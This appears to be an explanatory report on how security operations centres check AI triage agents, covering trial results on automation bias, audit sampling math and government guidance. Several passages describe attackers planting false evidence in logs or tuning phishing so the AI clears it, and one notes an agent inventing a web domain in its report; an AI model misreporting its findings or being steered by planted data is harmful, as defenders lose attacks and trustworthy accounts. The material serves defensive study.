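Each analyst judged 25 emails, drawn from 93 that Microsoft employees had reported. Eleven of the 93 were malicious. The analysts could inspect screenshots, links and attachments, but couldn't change earlier answers. Their pay depended on speed and accuracy, and catching a malicious email earned four times as many points as correctly clearing a harmless one.

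The agent had judged all 93 emails correctly, so Bono had to invent some mistakes. For a wrong "not malicious" verdict, Bono took a malicious email, reversed the agent's verdict and attached an explanation the agent had written for a similar harmless email. Bono also created wrong "malicious" verdicts for harmless emails. Each set of 25 contained one mistake of each kind, plus four malicious and 19 harmless emails the agent had judged correctly. This gave the agent a precision and recall of 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured on larger samples. Bono also told the aware group roughly how often each kind of verdict was right.

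### Large gains, mostly from reading less

With the agent's help, analysts found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group. Their F1 score rose by 77%, from 0.53 to 0.93.

Both figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that nobody reads the emails it clears. The aware analysts did read them, so Bono calculated the gains afterwards by combining their decisions on the flagged emails with the agent's decisions on the rest. Precision has to be 100% under these assumptions because analysts who see only malicious emails can't raise a false alarm. With the 80% agent, the F1 gain was 48%, and if 20% of the emails were malicious, analysts found 3.1 times as many malicious emails per minute.

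That is still a large improvement, but about 83% of the gain in speed came from not reading cleared emails, and the other 17% came from the agent's verdicts and explanations. With the 80% agent, the combined process caught 70% of the attacks and the control group caught 79%, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Bono's table gives the aware group's times as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email, 1.8 for a harmless one and 50.5 for the "full corpus". The unit must be minutes, not seconds, because nobody could open a folder of evidence and judge an email in two seconds. The last figure must be the time for all 25 emails, since five malicious and 20 harmless ones at those rates add up to 50. The aware group therefore took about 50 minutes and the control group about 57, and that difference was not significant either. Analysts who had the agent's verdicts but still read everything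 saved little time, if any.

### What happened when the agent was wrong

The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer for each kind of email.

| Email | Agent's verdict | Aware group wrong | Control group wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | Malicious | 12% | 18% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |
| Harmless | Malicious (inserted mistake) | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious | Not malicious (inserted mistake) | 46% | 17% |

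Seeing the agent's verdict prevented many false alarms when the agent was right about a harmless email. But when it had wrongly cleared a malicious one, 46% of the aware group (about 26 of 56 analysts) missed the attack, compared with 17% of the control group (about 9 of 52). Each analyst saw only one such email, so the true gap could plausibly be from about 12 to 46 percentage points.

Wrong "malicious" verdicts had no significant effect, and Bono concludes that analysts were not simply approving them. The aware group spent longer on malicious emails, which supports that conclusion. But the trial included so few wrong "malicious" verdicts that it could easily have missed an increase of 20 points. Analysts may also scrutinize a "malicious" verdict more than a "not malicious" one because it gives them something to look for rather than a reason to stop looking.

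The order of the emails might explain part of the 29-point gap. The aware group always saw the wrongly cleared email among the last 20, after the flagged ones, while the control group could see it at any point. The blind group had the same order as the aware group but no verdicts, so its results could separate the effect of the order from that of the verdicts, but Bono's table of errors covers only the other two groups.

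The inserted mistakes also used emails that the agent had caught. Emails that the agent actually misses might be harder for people to catch as well, in which case even the control group would miss more than 17%.

### Should anyone read the emails that the agent clears?

Microsoft's product already closes the emails it clears, so analysts never see them. Bono supports this policy, arguing that reviewing these emails takes a lot of time and adds little protection because analysts tend to agree with the agent.

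Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, 100 of them malicious, to an agent with 80% precision and recall. The agent flags 100 emails, of which 80 are malicious and 20 harmless. It clears the other 900, 20 of which are malicious. The table applies the error rates and times from Bono's trial to those 900 emails.

| What happens to the 900 cleared emails | Attacks missed, of 20 | Harmless emails called malicious, of 880 | Reading time |
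|---|---|---|---|
| The agent closes them | 20 | 0 | None |
| Analysts review them and see the verdict | About 9 | About 120 | About 27 hours |
| Analysts review them without seeing the verdict | About 3 | About 310 | About 36 hours |

Even analysts who see the verdict catch more than half of the attacks that the agent missed, so these figures don't support the claim that review adds little protection. The better argument for automatic closure is the work that review takes. Analysts spend about 2.5 hours reading for each extra attack they catch when they can see the verdict and 2.2 hours when they can't, and someone also has to deal with the additional false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage one successful phishing email could do.

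Real reviewers would probably catch fewer attacks than this. One in five of the control group's emails was malicious, but only one in 45 of the cleared emails would be. People who almost never find a malicious email may stop looking carefully, especially if they review emails for many hours instead of one.

The case for automatic closure also depends on how many attacks the agent misses, and attackers can influence that. The 80% recall is an average over ordinary phishing. An attacker can try different versions of an email, or test them on a copy of the product, and then send thousands of people a version that the agent clears. The agent might clear nearly all of those emails. With automatic closure, no analyst would see the cleared emails, even though each one is in the queue only because an employee found it suspicious.

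### Other trials report gains without testing wrong advice

A benchmark by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, and Dropzone AI, a company that sells AI analysts, found similar benefits. The researchers randomly assigned 148 participants to investigate two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins, with or without Dropzone's tool (Cloud Security Alliance press release, 2025). *Beyond the Hype* (Cloud Security Alliance, 2025) reports that analysts who used the tool finished 45–61% faster and were 22–29% more accurate. Dropzone is a corporate member of the association and supported the project, but the association says the company had no influence on the content.

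The size of the accuracy gain is unclear. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025) reports accuracy of 97% with the tool and 86% without it on one alert, and 85% and 81% on the other. Those are relative gains of about 13% and 5%, well below the headline figures. The discrepancy may come from different scoring methods.

The study also provides little evidence about automation bias. It concerned alerts where a person has to confirm a malicious finding, and the published summaries give no results for cases where the tool was wrong. Virtualization Review takes the fact that both groups were about equally confident in their answers as a sign that the tool caused no false assurance, but an analyst can accept a wrong answer without feeling more confident than usual. To detect over-reliance, the researchers would have had to give people wrong answers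 from the tool and count how many they accepted.

A second Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent* (Bono, Cheng and Lozano, 2025), gave 162 administrators tasks involving the rules for who may sign in to a company's systems. Those who had an AI agent were 48% more accurate and 43% faster. These results are good evidence that the agent helps when it works as intended but, like those of the first trial, they don't show what happens when an attacker has misled it.

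### Does experience protect people?

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a clearer test. Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
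|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misread more than half of the cases in which the AI's suggestion was wrong. An attacker could exploit this kind of trust. Analysts have good reason to believe a security tool that has been right for months, so they may miss the one mistake an attacker needs.

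Kahn and colleagues found much less automation bias among 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, than among 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants had a few seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%.

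Those percentages include trials where the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as trust in AI and practice scores, the estimated rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public. The researchers suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the gap, but the study can't show this because the public took the test in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, and cadets may differ from other students in ways the researchers didn't measure.

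The cadets were no better at accepting good advice. Both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, far more often than they followed bad advice. Training that makes analysts more sceptical could similarly lead them to dismiss real warnings in a SOC.

The rates may have been so low partly because participants had to give their own answer before they saw the advice. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) lists this among the methods that earlier research found to reduce over-reliance. In Microsoft's trial, by contrast, the aware group saw the agent's verdict on the same screen where they entered their own. The tasks in the two studies are too different to attribute the low rates to the order alone, and the experiment with cadets didn't test what happens when a machine fails to raise an alarm.

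Some of the practitioners interviewed by Thurner and colleagues argued that only experts can reliably spot the AI's mistakes, while others thought the tools help junior staff most. Interviewees also said that junior analysts trust AI suggestions more than senior analysts do. In almost all the interviews, over-reliance received the highest rating of the five risks discussed, mainly because it could lead to missed attacks.

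### Do explanations help people notice mistakes?

Analysts often ask for the AI's reasoning so they can check it. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than solving the problem alone, but can increase it otherwise. In Microsoft's trial, every wrong verdict came with a plausible explanation, and nearly half of the aware group still missed the attack.

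An AI's phrasing can also affect whether people follow its advice. In *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, Tariq, Singh and colleagues (2025) had 34 people sort emails with help from Llama2-7B, a small 2023 model, and 24 people look for intrusions in network data with help from GPT-4. None of the participants was a professional analyst. In the email task, the odds that a participant followed the AI's advice were almost five times as high when the AI gave a definite answer.

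People and AI did better together than either did alone. In the intrusion task, participants missed 41% of the attacks alone and GPT-4 missed 50%, but together they missed 25%. This suggests that they tended to miss different attacks. Practice may also explain some of the improvement, because everyone worked alone first. Each person judged only two samples with GPT-4.

The same experiment suggests that an attacker could turn this benefit into a loss by making GPT-4 wrong more often. Across both tasks, participants corrected a wrong answer with the AI's help in 28 cases, ignored correct advice in 14, and gave up a correct answer for a wrong one in 8. The AI helped overall because it was seldom wrong. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 gave a wrong answer in only 6 of 48 intrusion sessions, but that participants gave up a correct answer for the AI's wrong one in 5 of those 6.

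Some kinds of explanation may work better than others. In *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces*, Rajhans (2025) compared four kinds by having 12 analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts. Rajhans works for Palo Alto Networks, which sells security software.

| Explanation | Correct decisions | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| A bar showing the AI's confidence | 65% | 18.4 seconds |
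| Two or three sentences of reasoning | 71% | 16.7 seconds |
| What would have changed the verdict | 78% | 21.2 seconds |
| A confidence bar, with the reasoning available on request | 82% | 19.1 seconds |

Written reasoning alone was the fastest to use, but novices tended to trust it too much. Each percentage is based on 96 decisions, and there was no comparison group working without explanations or without the AI. Rajhans also doesn't report separate results for cases where the AI was wrong, so the study shows which displays led to better decisions overall, but not which one best helps people catch a mistake.

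Showing analysts what would have changed the verdict seems especially promising against planted evidence. In the web-server example, the tool might show that it would have escalated the alert if the visitor's software had not identified itself as a security scanner. An analyst could see at once that the verdict depended on the visitor's own claim. None of these studies tested this use.

An AI tool can also help analysts with their work without offering an answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people who saw a model's two most likely answers did better when the model was right but did not improve meaningfully when it was wrong. This difference did not appear when people worked through smaller parts of the problem without seeing the model's answers.

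*ContextBuddy* (Singh, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar approach to security alerts. Its assistant suggests which evidence to look at and shows how it counts for and against each possible explanation, but doesn't recommend a verdict. In a very small study of 13 non-experts, it improved accuracy by 21.1% and cut the time taken by 24%. However, an assistant that chooses the evidence can still mislead someone by leaving out the record that matters.

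### What analysts do in a working SOC

Experiments last an hour or so, which is too short to show habits that form over months. One SOC manager told Thurner and colleagues that people skip a review because the tool has been working well, then skip another, until the AI is making more of the decisions without anyone noticing. A few interviewees admitted that they don't always check the AI's output.

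Analysts were more cautious at the university SOC where Banstola and colleagues introduced their agent. At first, they didn't trust the agent's written account of what it had looked up, and one insisted on repeating the searches. They used it on only three tickets in about four weeks. The researchers then had the agent attach screenshots of the pages it had consulted, and analysts began using it much more.

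The language model can't produce screenshots, so they make invented results easier to spot. In one case, an analyst asked where a suspicious web domain in the agent's report had come from and discovered that it appeared in neither the alert nor any search result. But screenshots can't show which searches the agent never ran, and a genuine screenshot of a log may contain an attacker's false statement.

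The analysts also lowered the agent's verdicts far more often than they raised them. They downgraded 8 of the 30 alerts it called malicious. They closed 26 of the 40 uncertain ones as benign and raised only 2 to malicious. Judging by the published counts, they accepted all 38 of its "benign" verdicts. Most alerts at this SOC are harmless, so those verdicts may all have been correct. But nobody independently checked them, and the figures would be the same if the agent and the analyst had both missed an attack.

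## Which AI conclusions should a person verify, and how?

People also miss attacks and defer to machines, so a human check isn't automatically useful. The case for human verification depends on five premises.

1. Attackers write part of what the AI reads, so they can cause mistakes as well as wait for them.
2. When the AI wrongly dismisses an alert, people usually stop looking at it.
3. A second AI that reads the same records may make the same mistake.
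4. Some responses, such as wiping a server, are costly to undo.
5. A person with enough time and the right evidence will catch some of the AI's mistakes.

If these are all true, a person should check the dismissals that would do the most damage if wrong and the actions that are hardest to reverse, but not necessarily everything.

A tool's average error rate is a poor predictor of how it will perform against attacks that someone has already tested on it. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, describes a June 2026 case in which an attacker had several AI agents test malicious code against different security products to make the code harder to detect.

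### Are there too many alerts to check?

TechSpective describes a 2026 Ponemon Institute survey in which the average organisation received 4,330 alerts a day, had seven staff to handle them, and investigated 37% of the alerts. Crogl, which sells an AI platform for security teams, commissioned the survey. But an older study cited by Mohsin and colleagues reported similar figures of 4,484 alerts a day, with 67% ignored.

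Even the 37% may be an overestimate. It works out to about 229 alerts per person per day, or about two minutes each in an eight-hour shift. Analysts at the university SOC studied by Banstola and colleagues estimated that a routine ticket took them 8 to 20 minutes by hand. At ten minutes each, investigating all 4,330 alerts would take about 90 people.

A SOC therefore has to choose which alerts to investigate, and the choice depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Suppose an alert has probability p of being a real attack. Closing it has an average cost of p times the cost of a missed attack, and escalating it has an average cost of (1 − p) times the cost of a false alarm. Escalating is cheaper when

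p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed attack)

*Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (Chowdhury and Tanvir, 2026) applies this rule to security alerts. If a missed attack is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating an alert is a 1/11, or about 9%, chance that the attack is real. An analyst should therefore escalate even an alert that is 90% likely to be harmless.

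The same rule justifies closing most alerts. At the supercomputing centre described earlier, about one alert in 10,000 was connected to a successful attack. Without any other information about an alert, escalating it would make sense only if a missed attack were at least about 10,000 times as harmful as a false alarm.

The rule depends on a reliable estimate of p, but language models are often overconfident. An attacker who plants a harmless explanation is also trying to lower the AI's estimate. Chowdhury and Tanvir tested the rule in a simulation with two conventional classifiers, without human analysts or planted evidence.

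### Is automatic closure better than no review?

If nobody reads most alerts, an AI that reads all of them could catch attacks that would otherwise be missed. Suppose a queue contains 100 attack alerts, spread evenly. Analysts who investigate 37% of the queue will see 37 of them. The GPT-4.1 tool that missed 40% of attacks on ALERT-BENCH would escalate 60 at the same rate. GPT-5 recognised about 95% of attacks when researchers gave it the relevant network traffic.

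Analysts usually start with the alerts that look most serious rather than choosing at random, so the 37% they choose may contain far more than 37 of the attacks. The GPT-4.1 tool does better only if analysts would have seen fewer than 60. The survey figures count alerts rather than attacks, so they don't show how many attacks analysts would have seen. Attackers may also find it easier to learn which alerts a product closes than to predict which ones a busy analyst will skip.

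Still, automatic closure is probably better than leaving the same alerts unread, and a SOC that rejected it on principle could miss more attacks. It becomes harmful when it replaces a review that would have happened, or when people later assume that somebody checked a closed alert. They can easily make this mistake because an alert closed by AI comes with a reason to think it harmless. A SOC can reduce the confusion by labelling such alerts "closed by AI, not reviewed". If it also keeps them searchable, an investigator who later becomes suspicious of an address can find the earlier alerts about it.

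Cybersecurity Dive's sponsored article *AI-assisted detection is easy to trust. AI-led containment isn’t* (2026) reports a survey in which 91% of security practitioners planned to give AI more autonomy in 2027. The Ponemon respondents were more divided. 52% rated human analysts highly effective as the last line of defence in a SOC that uses AI, and 44% rated AI alone highly effective at reducing threats. All these figures reflect opinions rather than measured results.

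### What if the attack moves faster than people?

Waiting for approval can give an intruder time to spread. Bromiley told Help Net Security about an intrusion that began with a malicious software package. The attacker went from exploring the network to moving between machines within minutes. That step usually takes long enough for defenders to catch up.

In December 2026, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, called for faster containment of intrusions by AI agents. Its advice included tighter access controls and advance authorisation, according to Eddy (2026) in *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions*.

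By authorising some actions in advance, people can stay in charge without approving each one during an attack. For example, a team could let an agent isolate any employee's laptop for 30 minutes, but never the payroll server. A person would review the evidence in that time and decide whether to extend the isolation. The team would also need to limit how many laptops the agent can isolate at once, because an attacker who can trigger one isolation might be able to trigger hundreds.

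The need for speed is a much weaker objection to reviewing dismissals, because the AI can close an alert in seconds and a person can still reopen it the next day. Mohsin and colleagues cite a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach, so a review one day later could still be useful.

### What should the reviewer look at?

In Microsoft's phishing trial, analysts missed 46% of the attacks the agent had wrongly cleared when they saw its verdict, compared with 17% when they didn't. A SOC can therefore let the AI collect the records but hide its verdict until the reviewer has entered their own. If the two verdicts differ, a colleague can review the case. Hiding the verdict adds work, because analysts who didn't see it also raised more false alarms.

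Judging first doesn't help if the records are false. In the web-server example, a person who reads that the visitor's software is a security scanner may believe it, just as the AI did. Comparing the AI's summary with the raw records would show whether the AI had changed an address or left out a login, but it wouldn't expose the false claim about the scanner, which appears in both.

The reviewer therefore needs a source that the attacker couldn't write to. For the supposed scanner, that could be the company's list of approved tests. To check the suspicious login, the reviewer could phone the account owner on a number from the staff directory. Email would be a poor choice because the intruder may be reading the owner's mailbox and could reply. If the uploaded file appears to belong to the website's software, the reviewer can compare it with the publisher's copy.

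These checks are fairly quick, but somebody has to keep the list of approved tests up to date and make sure that an intruder on the web server can't edit it. If there is no independent source, the reviewer should escalate the alert, because the harmless explanation may have come from the attacker.

### What does each policy catch, and what does it cost?

The table estimates the review time for every 1,000 alerts that the AI closes. It assumes that each review takes ten minutes, that 5% of the closed alerts involve critical systems, and that reviewers catch 83% of wrong dismissals, as analysts who were not given a verdict did in Microsoft's trial.

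| Policy | What it can catch | What it misses | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before disruptive actions | A response aimed at the wrong machine or account | Attacks that the AI dismisses, since it requests no action | A delay before each action |
| Review of dismissals on critical systems | About 83% of the attacks wrongly dismissed there | Attacks on other systems | 8 hours |
| Judging before seeing the AI's verdict | Mistakes that people would otherwise accept | False evidence that also convinces people | More false alarms |
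| Checking raw records against the summary | Facts the AI changed, invented or left out | False statements in the records | Seconds if software compares addresses, minutes for a person |
| Confirming from a source the attacker couldn't write to | False claims, such as permission for a test | Cases with no such source | A search or phone call, plus upkeep |
| Random audit of 5% of closed alerts | Frequent or repeated mistakes | About 96% of single targeted attacks | 8 hours |

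Reviewing critical systems takes the same time as auditing 5% of all closed alerts, and it concentrates the work where a mistake would do the most damage. But an intruder can enter through an unimportant laptop and move to a critical server later, so a SOC that reviews only critical systems may miss the first signs. The 5% audit covers every system, but it has only a small chance of catching any particular attack.

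If the AI closed nearly all of the 4,330 daily alerts in the Ponemon survey, either policy would take about 36 hours of review a day, or the full working day of four to five of the seven staff. Reviewing only the most important 1% of closures would take about seven hours a day. The 83% catch rate is probably too high, since reviewers who rarely find an attack may pay less attention.

If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and is nearly always right, the approver may stop checking its requests. Asking only about disruptive actions would help, as would showing the evidence for choosing the target beside each request.

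### How much can a random audit detect?

Suppose 0.5% of the AI's closures are wrong, and a reviewer checks a random sample of 300. The chance that the sample contains at least one wrong closure is

1 − (1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ ≈ 78%

The reviewer won't recognise every mistake. With an 83% catch rate, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − (1 − 0.005 × 0.83)³⁰⁰ ≈ 71%

A reviewer who saw the AI's verdicts and caught only 54% of its mistakes would find one 56% of the time.

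An audit that finds no mistakes is weaker evidence of accuracy than it may seem. Even if 1.2% of closures were wrong, the reviewer with the 83% catch rate would find none in about one audit in 20. At 4,000 closures a day, a 1.2% error rate would mean 48 wrong closures every day.

When attacks are very rare, the audit may not show that a tool is useless. At the supercomputing centre, an AI that dismissed every alert would be wrong about only one in 10,000, so a sample of 300 alerts would have about a 3% chance of including a mistake.

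Simulated attacks would reveal such a tool much faster. If a SOC runs 50 and the AI dismisses ten, its missed-attack rate in the simulations is 20%. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026) advises organisations to test AI tools in their own environment, including with incomplete information and malicious activity. The result depends on how closely the simulations resemble real attacks, so some should include planted evidence.

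A SOC can also audit some kinds of closure more heavily than others. In the ALERT-BENCH tests, dismissals after empty searches were wrong about 18% of the time, roughly twice as often as other dismissals. Checking more of the dismissals that follow empty searches would find more mistakes per hour. Some of the sample should remain random, though, because attackers might learn which closures get extra attention.

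Auditing a random sample of the alerts an AI closes does little to stop a single targeted attack. If an attacker needs the AI to dismiss just one alert, a 5% audit in which reviewers catch 83% of the wrong closures they check has about a 4% chance of catching it (0.05 × 0.83). Auditing half of all closures would raise that chance to about 42% but take ten times as long. An attack that sets off 20 alerts is easier to find, since a 5% audit has a 64% chance of including at least one of them. Even then, the reviewer may reach it after the damage is done.

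### How do analysts check AI output at work?

At the university SOC, analysts did most of their checking outside the conversation with the AI. Banstola and colleagues found no follow-up message after the opening request in 91 of 108 tickets, and analysts asked for raw evidence in only six. But they added their own screenshots to 51 of the reports. In 12, they filled in details by hand, such as the owner of a device, because the AI's searches found nothing.

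Analysts often used local knowledge to decide whether an alert was benign. The AI was unsure about 15 alerts involving the same service, which makes a computer reachable from the internet. The analysts closed all 15 as benign because students often use the service. They were probably right, but an intruder could use it too, and knowing that most uses are harmless doesn't show that a particular use is.

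In 26 tickets, analysts deleted the AI's statement of uncertainty before filing the report. They may have had good reasons, but a later reader wouldn't know that the AI's conclusion had been uncertain. Analysts should keep the statement and explain what resolved the uncertainty.

The three most frequent users took a median of 8 to 21 minutes to close a ticket with the AI. Banstola and colleagues estimate that the tool saved them 30–50% of their time, but this relies on the analysts' own estimates of how long the work took without it. One analyst eventually said of the tool, "I don't work tickets without the Companion". The SOC had given access only to its more experienced analysts and had not officially approved the tool. Banstola and colleagues expected some caution for that reason, and said trust might change with official approval.

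Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) also found that trust grew with use in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. Two researchers spent six months in a multinational company's SOC building AI tools with its staff, who were sceptical at first but came to use the tools regularly. Hahn and colleagues also cite an experiment with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents, in which summaries written by AI alone often left out critical details or contained errors. Analysts working with the AI could produce clearer and more consistent summaries with less effort.

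These studies show that analysts check and correct AI output, but they don't measure how many of the alerts the AI wrongly dismissed are caught by analysts. To measure that, researchers would need to know which alerts were real attacks, as they do in a simulation.

### What does official guidance recommend?

On 1 May 2026, six agencies from Australia, the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released joint guidance on AI agents (CISA, 2026). In *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), they advise that the people who design or operate a system, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. A person should approve actions where a mistake would have serious consequences, such as resetting a system. The agencies also recommend that a person review any request to delete logs and that agents have no write access to them. These measures would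 help keep a misled agent from destroying the evidence of its mistake.

The agencies also suggest having several agents approve actions with moderate stakes and confirming critical facts against multiple sources. These checks offer less protection against planted evidence because all the agents or sources may depend on the same false log.

The guidance on AI in cyber defence, published later that month, is more permissive. It allows triage at machine speed, with human approval for actions that are high-impact or change a system. Agents may act alone only when the action is narrow, approved beforehand and reversible. The earlier guidance limits agents to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude much of a SOC's work if taken literally.

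Both documents focus more on what an AI does than on what it dismisses. The later one warns about over-reliance and "oversight fatigue", and advises checking AI output against evidence before acting. But closing an alert may not seem like an action. In the later document's example of a SOC, the organisation grows more confident that its AI can suppress false positives, and analysts review the incidents the AI prioritises. The example includes no check on the alerts the AI suppresses.

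According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published interim advice in August 2026 that calls for human oversight of AI agents, and is still preparing the formal version. NIST's *Cyber AI Profile*, a preliminary draft open for comments until January 2026, also covers AI in cyber defence. National Law Review reports that it emphasises human oversight of actions taken through AI.

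GAO lists 16 options for policymakers, which it does not present as recommendations. They include human authorisation for consequential actions, checks on AI output before and during use, and a fallback, such as fixed rules or manual procedures, for when an AI system fails or behaves unexpectedly. A SOC would need to practise using the fallback, especially if its analysts have stopped working tickets without AI.
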